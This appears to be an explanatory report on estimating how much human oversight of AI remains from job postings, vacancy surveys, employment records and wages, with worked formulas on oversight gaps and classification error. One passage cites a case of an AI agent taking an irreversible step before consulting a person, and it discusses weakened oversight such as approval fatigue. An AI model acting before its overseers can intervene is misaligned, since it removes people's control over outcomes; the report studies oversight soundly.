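# Tracking the Loss of Human Oversight of AI Through Labour Market Data

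## Human oversight work and the labour data that might reveal its loss

Human oversight of AI is the work of checking what AI systems produce or decide and correcting it where necessary. Companies and public bodies employ people to do this under many job titles, including content moderator, data rater, code reviewer, risk reviewer and remote assistant for driverless cars. Fewer people may be doing this work as AI systems take over more of the checking, but organisations seldom publish how much their staff still check. Researchers can estimate how much human judgement remains from job advertisements, vacancy statistics, employment records and wages, which are easier to obtain. The estimate is indirect because these data cover hiring and pay, whereas oversight depends on what staff examine and can change.

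Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, interviewed eleven TikTok data workers in London, with support from a trade union. The company's content moderators oversee AI as well as users, because they also correct and train its automated detection systems. They work through a queue of users' videos, mostly at double speed, and must watch each one to the end before deciding whether it breaks the platform's rules. The target was at first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds per video. Moderators have one minute to look up the relevant guideline, about the time allotted to three videos. They must keep their accuracy above 90%, and a quality analyst settles disputed decisions. The pay is £23,000 to £25,000 a year. Eleven interviews are too few to establish the typical workload, but they show what the job consists of.

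An *oversight function* is a kind of checking that people do on AI systems or their outputs, such as moderating content, reviewing code or approving decisions. A *dedicated oversight role* is a job whose main content is an oversight function, like the TikTok moderator's. Much checking is *embedded oversight*, which is one part of a job that has another main purpose. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors review students' chats with an AI system.

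Embedded oversight can disappear without any change in employment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Since 2023, a recommender system has offered them a list of candidates for each open position. They may assess the list, or skip it and search the database themselves. Payroll data would not distinguish a recruiter who assesses every list from one who approves every list without assessing it.

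### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on oversight usually classify human involvement by how close people are to the decision. Kaya and Bogers adopt a common three-way version. A person *in the loop* influences every decision cycle of the system. A person *on the loop* supervises and steps in only when needed. When people are *out of the loop*, the system runs without them. Collision detection works this way because no human reacts fast enough.

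Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, as a gate, if no decision is then made, and on the loop, as a switch, if the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or altered it. For example, a computer that acts only once a human approves has a gate, while one that gives the human a limited time to veto has a switch.

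If a person must approve every AI decision, either the number of reviewers or the speed at which they work must grow with the volume of decisions. A few people can supervise a very large volume, at least on paper, if their role is only to stop the system when necessary. A fall in reviewers per AI output may therefore mean that an organisation has moved from approval to supervision, and does not necessarily mean that nobody is watching.

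Having a person "in the loop" is also not necessarily safer than having one "on the loop". Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but oversees nothing. They reserve the term "human oversight" for a person on the loop who is prepared and positioned to monitor and intervene. The definition of an oversight function above is wider, because it includes approving decisions whether or not the approver exercises any judgement.

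People can move between these positions while keeping the same job title and salary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Newer users let the agent run with no manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, though an agent that runs without approval also gives its user more to interrupt.

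### Capacity, demand and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful definition of oversight for this section, although it covers only AI companies' use of AI to do their own research and development. Under its definition, an actor has oversight of that process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it.

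They then separate four quantities. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to oversee, including expertise, human labour and monitoring tools. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs, which rises with the volume of AI outputs, their error rate and the stakes. *Oversight achieved* is how much actually takes place. The *oversight gap* is what remains when one subtracts the oversight achieved from the demand:

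oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. If AI writes the routine code, researchers have more time to review it, and AI tools may help them do so. But companies may also employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge of the codebase they need to spot errors.

The formula does not include capacity, and Chan and colleagues stress that having the capacity for oversight does not guarantee that oversight is achieved. An organisation may skip checks to save money or through negligence. Researchers may use the time AI saves them on routine work to build more capable systems instead of reviewing.

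For driverless taxis, public evidence shows the capacity for oversight but not how much oversight is achieved. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent to about 43 cars. The agents answer questions from the driving system and do not watch the cars continuously. Estimating the oversight achieved would require at least the number of questions and how often the answers were right. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it.

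Of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, researcher headcount is the closest to labour market data. They would count AI researchers at the leading companies by team and seniority, and use data such as salaries to estimate how much the researchers' performance varies. A lower headcount could mean less oversight capacity and less oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues consider the metric fairly feasible, partly because outsiders can gather some of the data from public sources such as LinkedIn.

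They give two warnings that apply to most of what follows. Headcount responds to many things besides automation, such as funding cycles, labour market conditions and changes of strategy. It also may not fall as automation advances. When AI does most of a process but a step still needs a person, that person's work becomes more valuable because everything else waits for it. Headcount could then stay high, or even rise, until AI can do the last step too.

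Headcount also does not measure demand for oversight, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that it does. For example, suppose a company has 10,000 AI outputs a week that need a check, and 50 reviewers who check 180 each. They cover 9,000, leaving 1,000 unchecked. A year later, 30,000 outputs a week need a check, and the company has hired ten more reviewers who work at the same pace. They cover 10,800, leaving 19,200 unchecked. Employment in oversight has grown by a fifth, while the number of unchecked outputs has grown about nineteenfold. Chan and colleagues therefore want headcount tracked alongside other measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many defects slip through, and what AI systems may do without permission.

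### Four kinds of labour data

Researchers collect job postings in bulk from job boards and company websites. The postings describe tasks and required skills in detail, but one posting may represent one vacancy, several or none.

In an official vacancy survey, such as the US Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, a statistical agency asks a sample of employers how many positions they are trying to fill. The results include vacancies that never appear online. However, the US figures are broken down by industry, not occupation, so vacancies for content moderators can't be separated from much larger totals.

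Employment records cover people who already have jobs. They include payroll and tax data, household surveys and workers' profiles on professional networks.

Wage data come either from job postings, which list the wage offered, or from payrolls and surveys, which record what workers are paid. The two can differ a good deal. At TikTok, for example, lower accuracy means a lower salary, according to Gebrekidan.

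### From a job posting to a changed outcome

Anyone who infers a loss of oversight from such data relies on a chain with six stages: a posting leads to a hire, the hire adds to the staff in post, the staff spend time checking, the time produces informed judgement, and the judgement changes an outcome. From the staff in post onward, one can write the chain as a product:

errors corrected per week = N × h × k × e × d × a

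Here N is the number of reviewers, h the hours each spends checking per week, k the items checked per hour, e the share of those items that contain an error, d the share of errors that the reviewer notices, and a the share of noticed errors that the reviewer gets corrected. Suppose 100 reviewers each spend 30 hours a week checking 20 items an hour, and 5% of the items contain an error. If they notice 80% of the errors and get 90% of those corrected, they correct 2,160 errors a week. If the employer dismisses 20 reviewers, the figure drops to 1,728. The same drop occurs if all 100 stay but notice only 64% of errors. Labour data can reveal the dismissals but contain almost no evidence of the fall in detection. In practice the factors also depend on one another, since a reviewer who has to work faster will probably notice less.

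Job advertisements can be a poor guide to who is hired for oversight work. An employer may advertise and hire nobody, or fill an oversight job without advertising it to outsiders. Gebrekidan reports that most of TikTok's trust and safety workers in London began as moderators and were promoted. One moderator found the job through an agency, and in such cases the advertisement may name only the agency. Duplicate and outdated postings add further error.

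Hiring data also reveal little about current staff without data on how many people leave. Goreja (2025), citing the magazine *WIRED*, reports that more than 200 contract workers who rated and improved Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in 2025. Most of them worked for GlobalLogic or other contractors, so a count of Google's own employees would have missed both their work and the job losses. Work can also move to contractors while the original staff stay. One London moderator told Gebrekidan that TikTok had closed the in-house team for his language, passed the work to contractors, many of them in Portugal, and moved the team to moderating live video. That move by itself would not have changed a count of TikTok's London moderators, even though contractors had taken over their previous work.

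Staff who remain may have less time for each check. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the newspaper's account of a GlobalLogic rater whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of roughly 500 words, sometimes more. Her job title did not change, and she still counted towards the headcount.

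Time spent checking does not guarantee informed judgement either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic also acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower process too, in which people who hand tasks to AI get less practice at them and gradually lose the skill needed to catch its mistakes. Their paper is a position paper based on other researchers' findings, so it makes a good case that these failures occur, but a weaker one about how common they are among paid reviewers.

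*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. An employer whose job posting asks for experienced reviewers may therefore still get reviewers who follow an AI system when it is wrong.

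Finally, a reviewer can identify a problem but be unable to change the outcome. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Review can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) singles out the case where an AI agent consults a person only after taking an irreversible step, so the person is notified but has no control over it.

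Remote assistance for cars has a version of this problem by design, since Waymo's driving system can reject a human agent's advice. The company presents this as protection against bad advice, but it does not always work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a US National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The agent's input made the outcome worse, so even a full record of interventions would overstate how many errors people correct.

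## Deciding which jobs and tasks count as oversight

Few job advertisements use the word "oversight", so an analyst counting postings for oversight work has to identify them from the work they describe. A single task is easier to classify than a whole job. The analyst can decide most cases by asking whether the worker judges something or produces it, and whether an AI system produced what the worker judges.

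Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, usefully distinguishes two kinds of task. An *execution task* produces a first version of an output, such as a draft report or a piece of code. An *evaluation task* judges whether an output is correct and fit for use. Gan does not consider whether AI produced the output, so sports umpires and weld inspectors also count as evaluators. They oversee AI only if an AI system made the call or did the welding.

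*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, gives the example of an AI system that evaluates job applicants. A technician monitors the system's overall performance, compliance officers investigate reported fairness problems, and a hiring manager decides whether the system's evaluation of each applicant is adequate to use. The hiring manager is the hardest to classify because assessing applicants is an ordinary part of the job, and the job advertisement may not mention that the manager also has to assess the AI.

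It makes sense to start with the methods that take the least work. The analyst first uses occupation codes, job titles and keywords to collect a broad pool of candidate postings, then splits those postings into tasks and scores each task. Finally, someone reads a sample by hand to estimate how many postings the method got wrong. Some widely used figures rely only on a title or keyword search, so it helps to know what such a search leaves out.

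### Occupation codes and job titles

US statistical agencies sort jobs with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), a list of occupations with numeric codes. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*, every job gets exactly one code. A job that fits several occupations is coded under the one that requires the most skill or, if they require equal skill, the one that takes the most time. Because each job has only one code, the codes don't show oversight embedded in a job that is classified under another occupation.

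Dedicated oversight roles are only a little easier to track. A job that matches no detailed occupation goes into an "All Other" category with other unmatched jobs. The current codes date from 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules their replacements for use from 2028, so an occupation that emerged in between cannot have its own code until then.

Even experts often disagree about which occupation code fits a job advertisement. In *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024), two experts rechecked advertisements they had coded differently from the job board ePraca. One judged both codes correct in seven of 30 cases because the advertisement gave too little information to choose between them. After allowing for such cases, the experts still agreed with the board's most detailed codes only 76% and 72% of the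 time.

Job titles are more current, since employers write them afresh for each posting, but many are ambiguous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a list of titles that belong to a single occupation. It includes "criminal law professor" but not "painter", because a painter may work on canvases or on buildings. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, note that "data analyst" can belong to nine occupations. They built a tool that assigns a code from the title, and tested it on US visa filings in which employers had stated both. It matched the employer's six-digit code for 32% of the distinct pairs of title and code, or 47% with more weight on common pairs. No tool could have scored very high, because the average title appeared with about 21 different codes. Some employers may also have picked a code for its wage, since the code affects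 the minimum they must pay a guest worker.

Searching job titles for "AI" also picks up jobs that don't involve oversight. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts the standardised US job titles under which at least five postings in a quarter have "AI" in the employer's own title. The count rose from 159 in early 2023 to 822 in early 2026. The postings include jobs such as "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)", where AI is a tool. Two growing groups are people who create or review training data for AI models and coaches who teach colleagues to use AI. An "AI trainer" could create data, review it or coach colleagues, and only the reviewing is oversight. Indeed had to exclude Italy because "ai" is an everyday Italian word meaning "to the".

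### Keywords and "AI governance"

Searching the full text of postings can find embedded oversight, since the description may mention a checking duty that the title leaves out. But employers mention AI for many reasons. In 2025 Indeed Hiring Lab took US postings that contained at least one of 591 AI-related keywords and analysed the words around each mention. In 52% of them, the employer wanted someone to build AI or use it directly. About a quarter gave no clear context, with phrases like "we are an AI-first company". About 14% referred to AI tools that the employer used for recruitment, and in food preparation these made up 95% of the AI mentions. None of the categories was about checking what AI produces.

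Job postings are also mentioning AI more often. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the share of US postings on Indeed that mention AI reached a record 4.2% at the end of 2025. A fixed list of keywords will therefore catch more and more postings that have nothing to do with oversight.

Updating the list creates a different problem, because part of any increase could come from the longer list. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), for example, uses figures from Lightcast, a company that compiles online postings. Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it lists at least one AI-related skill, and it revises the list of skills every year. An analyst can avoid this problem by applying the latest list to every year of data, although few old postings will contain the new terms.

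A narrower phrase such as "AI governance" is also a poor marker. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, studied 1,143 US postings for privacy jobs, collected from LinkedIn and Indeed in the summer of 2025. AI came up in 51% of the descriptions but in only 68 of the titles (6%), so a search of titles alone would have missed most of the postings that mention AI. Employers often add AI duties to an existing privacy job, as with "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance".

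The 51% figure does not show that half of these jobs involve oversight. Yener and colleagues also found 18 topics in the postings using a topic model, a program that groups texts by similar wording. Only one topic, with 3.85% of the postings, was mainly about monitoring AI models for risk. A further 1.75% of postings were about legal governance of AI products, and AI also appeared in a topic on data governance. The program puts each posting under at most one topic, so these figures probably miss some monitoring work, but the gap between 51% and 4% is still very wide.

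Part of the reason is that Yener and colleagues use "AI governance" to mean the structures and policies through which organisations oversee AI systems and manage their risks. Writing an AI policy is governance in this sense, but it is an execution task, and a lawyer can advise on an AI product without ever seeing its outputs. The phrase therefore picks up jobs that involve no checking. It can also miss jobs that consist almost entirely of checking, such as those of the TikTok moderators who correct an automated detection system, because advertisements for them need not mention governance.

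Yener and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure how often a keyword match was correct, although they read 100 postings to find terms missing from their lists. Their 51% measures how employers word their postings, and an analyst would need a separate check before using it as a count of any kind of work.

### Scoring tasks as execution or evaluation

The fourth method is to classify tasks instead of jobs. Most such research starts from the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and lists short task statements for each, such as "Compute payment schedules". O\*NET also contains ratings of how important various tasks, skills and activities are in each occupation. Many of these ratings come from surveys of workers. Meisenbacher and colleagues point out that the surveys are small, with 71 responses per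 occupation on average, and that the oldest data are from 2006.

Gan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score all 19,265 task statements in the November 2021 edition. The scale runs from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. Gan gave the model only the task statements, without the occupation titles. The instructions stress that evaluation is not the same as non-routine work. In the worked examples, entering patient data (95) and performing a complex heart operation (90) both count as execution, while inspecting each weld against a specification (12) and deciding which research grants to fund (5) count as evaluation.

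An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores:

occupation score = sum of (weight × task score) ÷ sum of weights

O\*NET labels some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Gan gives core tasks a weight of 2 and supplemental tasks a weight of 1. An occupation with two core tasks that score 90 and 20, and a supplemental task that scores 10, would score (180 + 40 + 10) ÷ 5 = 46. Other reasonable weights gave nearly the same ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average white-collar occupation scores 0.62, insurance underwriters 0.30, accountants and auditors 0.43, and mathematicians 0.73. These are averages over task statements, so a score of 0.62 does not mean that people spend 38% of their time evaluating.

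To test the scores against human judgement, Gan drew 200 statements at random and had four people score each one without seeing the occupation titles, the model's scores or each other's answers. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores. Gan calculates that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.89, because the four disagreed so much. Any two of them differed by about 24 points on average, and one person's scores averaged 55.5 while another's averaged 74.3.

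Gan also correlated each coder with the average of the other three. These correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, while the model's correlations with the same averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. The model therefore matched the consensus more closely than any single coder did. There is no outside standard for checking whether the consensus is right.

The disagreement matters most for counting evaluation tasks. Gan sorts scores into evaluation (0 to 35), mixed (36 to 64) and execution (65 to 100). Two human coders put a task in the same class only 58% of the time on average, so the number of evaluation tasks depends a good deal on who codes them. Comparisons over time are safer, provided that the same model scores every year's tasks in one run. When Gan had a sample of unchanged tasks rescored some months later, their scores moved by 6.5 points on average.

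The new scores add little to predictions about whole occupations. O\*NET already rates occupations on activities such as inspecting, monitoring and judging quality, and Gan combined these ratings into a single measure of evaluation. Adding the execution score to that measure explained only another 0.6% of the variation in white-collar employment growth between 2019 and 2025. With a fuller set of controls, the execution score added 1.1%, compared with 5.8% for the O\*NET measure. The advantage of Gan's method is that an analyst can apply the same instructions to any sentence that describes a task, including one in a job posting, whereas the O\*NET ratings exist only for occupations.

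O\*NET's task statements are a weak basis for identifying oversight of AI. The edition that Gan scored predates ChatGPT, and the statements can be very general. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) looks at the occupation closest to that of a researcher at a leading AI company. The first task O\*NET lists for that occupation is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything such a researcher does.

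Epoch AI, a research organisation, has drafted a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in AI research, including watching training runs and catching problems as they arise. It also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 to 5, using its own rough judgement. At level 2, AI helps with parts of the task while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At level 4, AI completes most of the task and the person supervises, corrects and approves. As a task moves from level 2 to level 4, the person's role changes from mostly execution to mostly oversight, but the task's name on the list stays the same.

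### Finding tasks in the text of a posting

Job postings describe particular jobs, so they can avoid some of O\*NET's limits. Meisenbacher and colleagues worked with more than 155 million US job advertisements from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a non-profit partnership between employers and state workforce agencies. Their open-source tool finds tasks in two steps. A small language model first classifies each sentence by whether it describes a task. A second model then converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matches it to the O\*NET statement with the most similar numbers. The tool keeps only matches with a similarity of at least 0.90 out of 1.

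A tool's *precision* is the share of the items it flags that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of all correct items that it flags. Meisenbacher and colleagues estimate a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, using other language models as judges. They deliberately chose a strict cut-off. In an early hand check, only 7 of 165 matches above it were wrong, compared with 65 of 90 below it. However, the strict cut-off also makes the tool miss nearly half of the tasks it should flag.

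An advertisement for a barista shows both kinds of error. The tool correctly found serving drinks and restocking shelves, but it also returned "Determine packaging requirements" and "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel", which are hard to find in the text. The advertisement asked the barista to help with quality control, its closest thing to an evaluation task, and none of the five matched tasks covered that. A sentence about checking a chatbot's answers would probably be missed too, because the tool can match it only to tasks that O\*NET already lists.

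In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the tasks in each of 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies from 2018 to 2026, producing 2.7 million tasks. Unlike a standard task list, this preserves the differences between jobs with the same title. O\*NET has 13 tasks for all economists, while the 2,818 economist vacancies contained about 24,000. When the researchers estimated how much of each task AI could do, profession and grade together explained only 4% of the variation, while 65% was between tasks within the same role. The work of checking may well be just as uneven, in which case an occupational average would reveal little about a particular job.

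The drawback is that the number of tasks depends on who splits up the job description. In a sample of 200 job descriptions, the language model found 12 tasks per advertisement on average and a human reviewer found 8. Ledingham and colleagues interpret this as a finer breakdown of the same work. This doesn't affect the share of evaluation tasks if the model splits all kinds of task equally, but it may not. Suppose a human reader finds eight tasks in a posting, two of which (25%) are evaluation. If the model splits only the execution tasks and finds twelve tasks in total, the evaluation share drops to 17% even though the job is the same.

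The order of the tasks can also matter. Ledingham and colleagues assume that employers list the most time-consuming duties first, so they give each task three quarters of the weight of the one before it. In a posting with eight tasks, the last one accounts for less than 4% of the job, instead of 12.5% with equal weights. If employers tend to add "review AI-generated drafts" at the end of a list, this method would give embedded oversight very little weight, so the results are worth calculating both ways.

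Once the analyst has the tasks, they can ask the two opening questions about each one. They should count postings where most of the work is evaluating AI outputs separately from those with only one or two such tasks, partly because missed tasks affect the two groups so differently. If a tool has a recall of 0.56 and its misses are independent of each other, a posting with one oversight task has a 44% chance of dropping out of the count, while a posting with three has a less than 9% chance.

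Embedded oversight may also account for most of the growth. Ledingham and colleagues used a language model to redesign 10,000 civil service roles, giving AI the tasks it could do. In the redesigned roles, the share of working time spent on assurance tasks rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, and the model mostly replaced the automated tasks with reviewing AI output. No department has carried out the model's proposals. But if employers make similar changes, a count limited to dedicated roles would miss the increase.

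### Correcting the count for misclassified postings

Whichever method the analyst uses, some of the flagged postings will be wrong and some oversight postings will be missing. If hand-labelled samples give the precision and recall, a simple formula corrects for both:

estimated oversight postings = flagged postings × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a method flags 3,000 postings in the first year, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 70%. Of those, 1,800 are for oversight work. They make up 70% of all oversight postings, so the total is about 2,571. In the second year the method flags 3,300 postings. Recall stays at 70%, but precision falls to 45% because more employers mention AI in passing. Of the flagged postings, 1,485 are for oversight work, and the estimated total is about 2,121. The raw count rises by 10% even though the estimated number of oversight postings falls by more than 17%.

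The correction's accuracy depends on the samples used to estimate precision and recall. If the analyst labelled 200 flagged postings in each year and got exactly these precision figures, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 32% to almost no fall, even if recall were known perfectly. A serious estimate needs more labels than that and should be reported with its margin of error.

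The sample also has to resemble the real task. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri (2026) tested how well a language model could identify machine learning job postings that asked for certain skills. For communication, it had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.86. For collaboration, both figures were 0.98, but only four postings in the test set did not ask for collaboration, so a program that always answered "yes" would also have done well. The test also left out the difficult postings by using only those on which the human labellers agreed. For oversight, the difficult postings are the ones that matter, and the correct answer for most postings is "no".

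That imbalance makes recall much harder to measure than precision. In the first year of the example, the method misses about 771 oversight postings. If these are scattered among a million unflagged postings, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain at most one of them. A more efficient method is to sample more heavily from jobs where embedded oversight is likely, such as editing, recruitment and software development, and then weight the results to represent the full set of postings.

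The analyst needs to do this every year because the result is sensitive to recall. The example assumes that recall stays at 70%. If it fell to 58% in the second year, the estimated total would be about the same as in the first, and there would be no decline to report. Such a fall is quite plausible, because employers who stop advertising for dedicated reviewers and add the checking to other jobs also tend to drop the words that a search relies on. An analyst who kept using the old recall figure would then report a loss of oversight when the work had moved to other staff.

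## Choosing posting data and correcting its biases

A count can still mislead after the analyst has classified every posting correctly, because postings are an uneven record of hiring. The number of postings in a data set depends on more than the number of vacancies:

observed postings = V × a × r + g

Here V is the number of vacancies, a is the share of them that reach the data set, r is the average number of postings for each vacancy that does, and g is the number of postings with no vacancy behind them. Suppose companies have 1,000 vacancies for reviewers. If 60% of these reach the data set, with an average of 1.2 postings each, and there are 150 postings with no vacancy behind them, the count is 870. A year later the companies have 800 vacancies and 60% still reach the data set, but these now average 1.4 postings each, and there are 200 postings with no vacancy behind them. The count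 is 872, even though vacancies have fallen by a fifth.

A bias that stays the same from year to year does less harm. If a and r are constant and g rises and falls in step with V, the percentage change is right even though the level is wrong. Anyone tracking a loss over time should therefore worry most about biases that change. (When higher interest rates cut hiring, the data are right and only the explanation is in doubt.)

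### The main sources

Lightcast has the widest reach. Its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* lists over 220,000 current and past sources worldwide, all of them public job boards or company websites. The company extracts titles, employers, skills and other details from each advertisement. The data go back to at least 2010, the first year covered by Cammeraat and Squicciarini's (2021) OECD study of the data's quality. Researchers generally have to buy a licence, and they can't inspect the models that turn the text into data.

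The NLx collects advertisements from more than 300,000 US employers that hire workers directly. Approved researchers get the full text free after signing a data use agreement, according to WAPES's *Real-time job posting data now available through NLx Research Hub at NASWA* (2022). They can download monthly files or use a programming interface, as NASWA's *NLx Research Hub* explains. The monthly files that Meisenbacher and colleagues used begin in September 2015, and older records are less reliable. The NLx probably covers federal contractors better than average, because it helps them file their postings with state employment offices, as they are required to do.

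Indeed combines advertisements that employers place on its site with others it gathers elsewhere. Indeed Hiring Lab uses this data to publish analyses and a wage tracker. These publications are useful for following the market as a whole, but an analyst who wants to score tasks needs the text of each advertisement.

Revelio Labs also collects postings, but its more distinctive source is workers' profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. Its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes a sample of about 104 million profiles, or 65% of the US workforce. The company weights them to match official statistics. For example, if only a quarter of the nurses in a state are likely to have a profile, each nurse in the sample counts as four. People are slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, so Revelio also estimates the moves they have not yet reported. It releases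 national figures every month, but only for broad occupational groups, which are too coarse to isolate reviewers.

Economists have used data going back to 2001 from the official Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). However, the survey doesn't report openings by occupation, and according to Revelio Labs, which sells a competing product, only about 35% of sampled employers now respond.

For most US research on oversight, the NLx is the best place to start, because the analyst can read the postings' text and check every step. Lightcast is the better choice for research that covers more than one country. Profiles and JOLTS are more useful for checking a posting count than for replacing it.

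### Uneven coverage of occupations

Employers recruit online for some jobs much more than for others. LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* summarises a study by the economist Marissa Hashizume, who compared about 11.5 million expired NLx postings with the job changes that workers reported in a US household survey in 2025. For most of the 22 broad occupational groups, the share of postings was within two percentage points of the share of job changes. However, computer and mathematical jobs made up 7% of postings and 4% of job changes, healthcare practitioners 14% and 5%, and construction 2% and 6%. A total based on NLx postings will therefore give too much weight to the checking that software developers and clinicians do.

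The skew depends on the source. Indeed Hiring Lab compared Indeed's postings from 2018 to 2022 with official vacancies and found that Indeed overrepresented construction jobs in all eight countries and underrepresented healthcare jobs in most. The NLx has the opposite pattern. Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks, since Indeed had to convert job titles into industries. Even so, analysts can't apply one source's correction factors to another.

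Posting data can also match the total number of vacancies but misrepresent the mix of jobs. Lightcast reports that since 2013 its monthly count has averaged 99.1% of the JOLTS figure. But *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD paper that compares Lightcast with official vacancy data in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, finds that the match is considerably better for regions than for occupations or industries. This is a problem for studying oversight, which depends much more on the occupation than on the region. A companion paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries*, makes similar comparisons for ten countries and notes that many countries lack detailed and current statistics on labour demand. In those countries, researchers may have nothing to correct the postings against.

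The usual test for bias in posting data is to compare each occupation's share of postings with its share in official data. New hires are a fairer benchmark than employment, because an occupation with high staff turnover needs many postings just to stay the same size. Indeed's shares correlate at 0.72 to 0.86 with shares of new hires in the UK, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, but only at 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain. The analyst should repeat the test for every year, because a change in bias can look like a trend in hiring. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that managers, already overrepresented in the NLx data, have become more so over time.

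Researchers can correct this by weighting the postings so that each occupation has its official share, as Cammeraat and Squicciarini propose for Lightcast's data. A worked example is at the end of this section. Weighting can't correct a skew within an occupational group. If companies advertise online for software developers but find code auditors in the same group through personal contacts, both get the same weight and auditors remain underrepresented.

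### Duplicates

The same advertisement often appears on several sites, so Lightcast discards up to 80% of the advertisements it collects. It treats two advertisements as one posting if they have the same job title, employer and location and appear within 60 days of each other. After 60 days the count starts again, so a company that advertises one reviewer position on different sites every day for a year will appear to be recruiting for about six positions.

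Mass hiring produces the opposite error. If a contractor advertises 150 separate moderator jobs in one city under the same title, the rule merges them into one posting. When an advertisement states the number of openings, Lightcast collects it, and the analyst should use that number instead of counting the posting once.

Duplicates can make a source look larger than it is. Meisenbacher and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by a University of Virginia team of NLx and Burning Glass (now Lightcast) postings for the same region and period. Burning Glass had 24% more postings, but 29% of them were duplicates, compared with 6% in the NLx. That leaves 88 distinct postings in Burning Glass for every 94 in the NLx. Lightcast may have improved since then, so the comparison is worth repeating on current data.

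Software job postings can also include duplicates, because an employer may advertise a single remote position in dozens of states. The NLx tries to remove these duplicates from its national figures, but they can still inflate the count for an individual state.

To see whether duplicates affect a result, the analyst can recount with deduplication windows of 30, 60 and 120 days. If the trend changes noticeably, it's better to group postings by employer and similar text, and count each group once for each month it is active. This still groups separate vacancies that have identical text, so the stated number of openings matters here too.

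### Ghost jobs and evergreen advertisements

A *ghost job* is an advertised job that the employer is not currently trying to fill. Axios (2026) reports that ghost jobs make up 18–22% of postings in a typical quarter, according to internal data from Greenhouse, a recruitment software company. Employers may post them to build a pool of future applicants or to look as if they are growing.

*Why is it so hard to find a job now* (Ng, 2024) reached a similar figure, up to 21%, by a very different method. Ng collected 269,347 English-language reviews of job interviews from Glassdoor and used language models to pick out those that suggested a ghost job. Larger companies and specialised fields had more of them. The evidence is rather weak. One of Ng's example reviews came from an applicant who heard nothing for three months and was asked nothing about competence, which could just as easily describe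 a disorganised employer. The sample also leaves out every ghost job for which nobody got an interview.

Ghost jobs make hiring look stronger than it is, and the bias may be growing. Ng quotes Revelio's chief economist as saying that one posting in five led to no hire in 2018, and one in two in 2024. If each of the other postings led to one hire, 1,000 postings would represent 800 hires in 2018 and 500 in 2024. At those rates, hires of reviewers would have fallen by more than a third even if the number of postings had stayed the same. But a posting that leads to no hire isn't always a ghost job. A recruiter quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, suspects that many are old postings that nobody took down.

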